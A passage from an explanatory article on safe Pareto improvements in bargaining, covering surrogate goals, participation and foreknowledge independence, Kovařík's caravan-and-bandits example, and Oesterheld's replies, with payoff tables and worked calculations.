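| **Average payoffs** | 5, 3.75 | 5.15, 3.85 | 5, 3.75 |

If behaviour adjusts, clashes become about three times as frequent, which cancels the whole benefit for both parties. A safer failure can therefore leave everyone no better off. The exact cancellation is specific to this equilibrium, in which each party does equally well by holding out or giving way, and the payoff from giving way is unchanged. In the two equilibria without randomising, one party always gives way, so the fallback is never used.

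DiGiovanni argues that SPIs such as surrogate goals and simulated conflict preserve bargaining power, because each party makes the same demands as in its original strategy. They therefore avoid two ways that attempts to reduce conflict can backfire: higher demands, which make clashes more likely, and lower demands, which make a party easier to exploit. He adds that this holds only if all else is equal. Although an SPI can leave a strategy's demands unchanged, a party that expects to use one may choose a more demanding strategy in the first place. A counterpart who anticipates this will take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands.

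### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

It is an open question how a counterpart would test whether its participation in an SPI encourages the other party to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions. A party satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had its counterpart not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

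One condition can hold while the other fails when a party sets its demand before it learns what the other side has decided. In DiGiovanni's example, somebody demands 60% of a pie whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if they had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Participation independence holds because the refusal does not change the demand, but foreknowledge independence fails because expecting an SPI raised the demand by ten percentage points.

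DiGiovanni also gives working definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence for parties who submit programs. Both require that a party's program make the same demands after the SPI as before it. Participation independence also requires that the party would have chosen the same original program if the others had in fact used theirs without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence instead requires that the party would have chosen the same original program if the party had believed the others would use theirs without the SPI. He is not confident that he would still endorse these definitions after further thought.

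If A satisfies participation independence, joining an SPI with A leaves B's bargaining position no worse than refusing would. The condition holds when parties commit simultaneously and independently, as in DiGiovanni's work with Clifton and Macé, because A cannot adjust its program to a decision it has not seen. Together with their assumptions about punishment, this is enough for each party to prefer the SPI.

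Participation independence is not enough to prevent moral hazard. In the table above, A and B can satisfy it by choosing how often to hold out without knowing whether the other will accept the fallback. Given how often A holds out, B does no worse by accepting the fallback. Yet both hold out more often than they would without the prospect of a fallback, and neither is better off as a result (own analysis).

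Foreknowledge independence would exclude this response, and it also protects people who never use SPIs. Suppose A demands 6 of the ten units because it expects a harmless failure, while B demands 5 and refuses the SPI. They now clash with the full original harm, although A's usual demand of 5 would have been compatible with B's (own example). DiGiovanni counts this in the condition's favour, because an AI system that keeps the demands it would have made without an SPI does no extra damage if others turn the SPI down. Some researchers consider the condition important, but he finds it less clear what argument would lead a counterpart to insist on it.

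If foreknowledge independence is required, a party would have a stronger case for adopting a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, because a delegate that already has the goal has no reason to inflate its demands.

### The caravan and the bandits

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, whose main objection DiGiovanni cites in connection with foreknowledge independence, examined what happens when everybody knows about SPIs in advance. He thinks the guarantee works fully only if people behave outside the dispute as if SPIs did not exist. In his example, the parties have already sent out their delegates and can no longer influence them when an unexpected "Surrogate Fairy" offers a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. This contract comes too late to change the delegates' strategies, but a familiar and widely used SPI can change them because people choose their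 delegates with it in mind.

The change may be hard to detect, because somebody could make a delegate more aggressive without leaving a trace. People could also come to favour tougher delegates without intending to, or tougher delegates could do better and spread.

In Kovařík's example, a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods meets bandits in a forest. Each side spends $1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead and end up with 0. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and they split the rest, for payoffs of (3, 3). If the caravan resists, everybody gets hurt and the goods are lost, for (−2, −2). Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and the payoffs are (4, 4). If it resists, it loses nothing and the payoffs are (9, −1).

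If the merchant had fixed the caravan's response beforehand, the SPI would benefit both sides. But suppose that the merchant decides how the caravan will respond while the bandits decide whether to use the SPI, and that they always demand a share:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the caravan does. Once they use it, the merchant does better by ordering resistance. In the only equilibrium, the bandits get −1, although they would have got 3 if the SPI had not been available.

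One may not mind that robbery has become unprofitable. If the bandits can take up farming, which is worth 1 to them, they do so, and the caravan travels in peace. Kovařík then replaces the bandits with rangers who charge for keeping the forest clear of monsters. Without the rangers, the route is too dangerous to use. Now the rangers leave, the merchant stops trading, and the payoffs are 0 for the merchant and 1 for the rangers. Both had 3 before, so the possibility of an SPI has left both worse off.

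The outcome differs in other circumstances. If the same parties meet repeatedly, the bandits can keep using the SPI as long as the caravan gives in, and return to their weapons if it resists. If the bandits can visibly commit first, their best choice is to reject the SPI, because the caravan gives in to armed men. If many groups of merchants and bandits meet at random and copy whatever works best, the bandits adopt the SPI, the merchants learn to resist, and the bandits eventually leave. Kovařík concludes that one cannot judge an SPI from the dispute alone.

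### Whether people can act as if SPIs did not exist

Caspar Oesterheld replied that he and his co-author were aware of this condition, and that meeting it is less unrealistic than Kovařík suggests. An agent that changes its own goals makes all its later decisions with the new goals. If the dispute is isolated, there are few outside decisions to distort. Oesterheld also describes two people who each send a lawyer to settle a dispute and agree to pay the lawyers only according to the payoffs in the SPI's instructions. A client may beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea.

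The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld doubts that people can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, and thinks many would use their regular one. Kovařík suspects people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. Neither offers evidence.

Another reply is that the caravan should promise to work out how it would respond if all demands were armed, and then follow that policy against everyone. Promising only to treat armed and unarmed demands the same is too weak, because the merchant can raise the chance of resistance to both. If more than half of the bandits come unarmed, a caravan that always resists does better than one that always gives in (own calculation from Kovařík's payoffs). Bandits should therefore leave their weapons at home only for a caravan that makes the stronger promise.

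Kovařík agreed that the stronger promise would solve the problem but did not know how anyone could make it. Once SPIs are common, a world without them may be so different that nobody can tell what the caravan would have done there. The promise is close to foreknowledge independence and is similarly hard to verify (own analysis). An AI system that others can inspect might make this promise more credibly than a merchant can. Kovařík accepts that such commitments are more realistic for a very powerful AI system, though such a system might also discover SPIs by itself.

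### Whether safer failures invite threats

Even if demands stay the same, a safer failure can change whether a party makes a threat. In the earlier example in which talks fail one time in five, A averages 4 without its threat, 5 with it, and 5.2 with an SPI that makes failure harmless while both still bargain as if the threat stood. Suppose preparing the threat lowers A's payoff by 1.1. Without the SPI, A would not prepare it, and B would average 4. With the SPI, A would do better to prepare it, and B would average 2.8 (own calculations). The SPI improves on a carried-out threat, but B ends up worse off than without the SPI because A would not otherwise have made the threat.

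Baumann recommends that a surrogate goal make threats neither more nor less attractive, which addresses this risk. He calls this property threatener-neutrality. In the example, A would still have to lose one unit when a threat fails. But any incentive for A to target the surrogate goal instead of the supplies makes threats slightly more profitable, so exact neutrality conflicts with reliable deflection (own analysis). In the caravan example, a cheap toy weapon would likewise attract more robbers, and one suggestion is to require that an attack with it cost them almost as much as one with a real weapon.

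Kovařík observes that the SPI is neutral by definition if it comes as a surprise, since nobody has had a chance to adjust. When people expect it, one side can lose, as the bandits do. He mentions side payments to the loser as a possible remedy but does not work out the details.

He also suggests that a party in a series of disputes might refuse an SPI that would help it now, so that others think it needs a better offer next time. The problem is worse when parties have private information, because accepting or refusing reveals something about what they want. A trusted third party could learn each side's payoffs privately and design a suitable SPI, but in repeated dealings, accepting it would still send a signal.

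It is also unclear why people do not already use SPIs if they work. Kovařík suggests that they may do so without noticing, as when an argument ends in shouting instead of a fistfight, though fear of the police could explain this equally well. Companies might avoid a price war in a similar way, but competition law usually forbids such agreements because customers benefit from the conflict. Kovařík guesses, with about 75% confidence, that SPIs will turn out to restate informal methods that people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Oesterheld finds it unclear what this claim means, and maintains that one can construct fairly plausible situations in which SPIs make a substantial difference.
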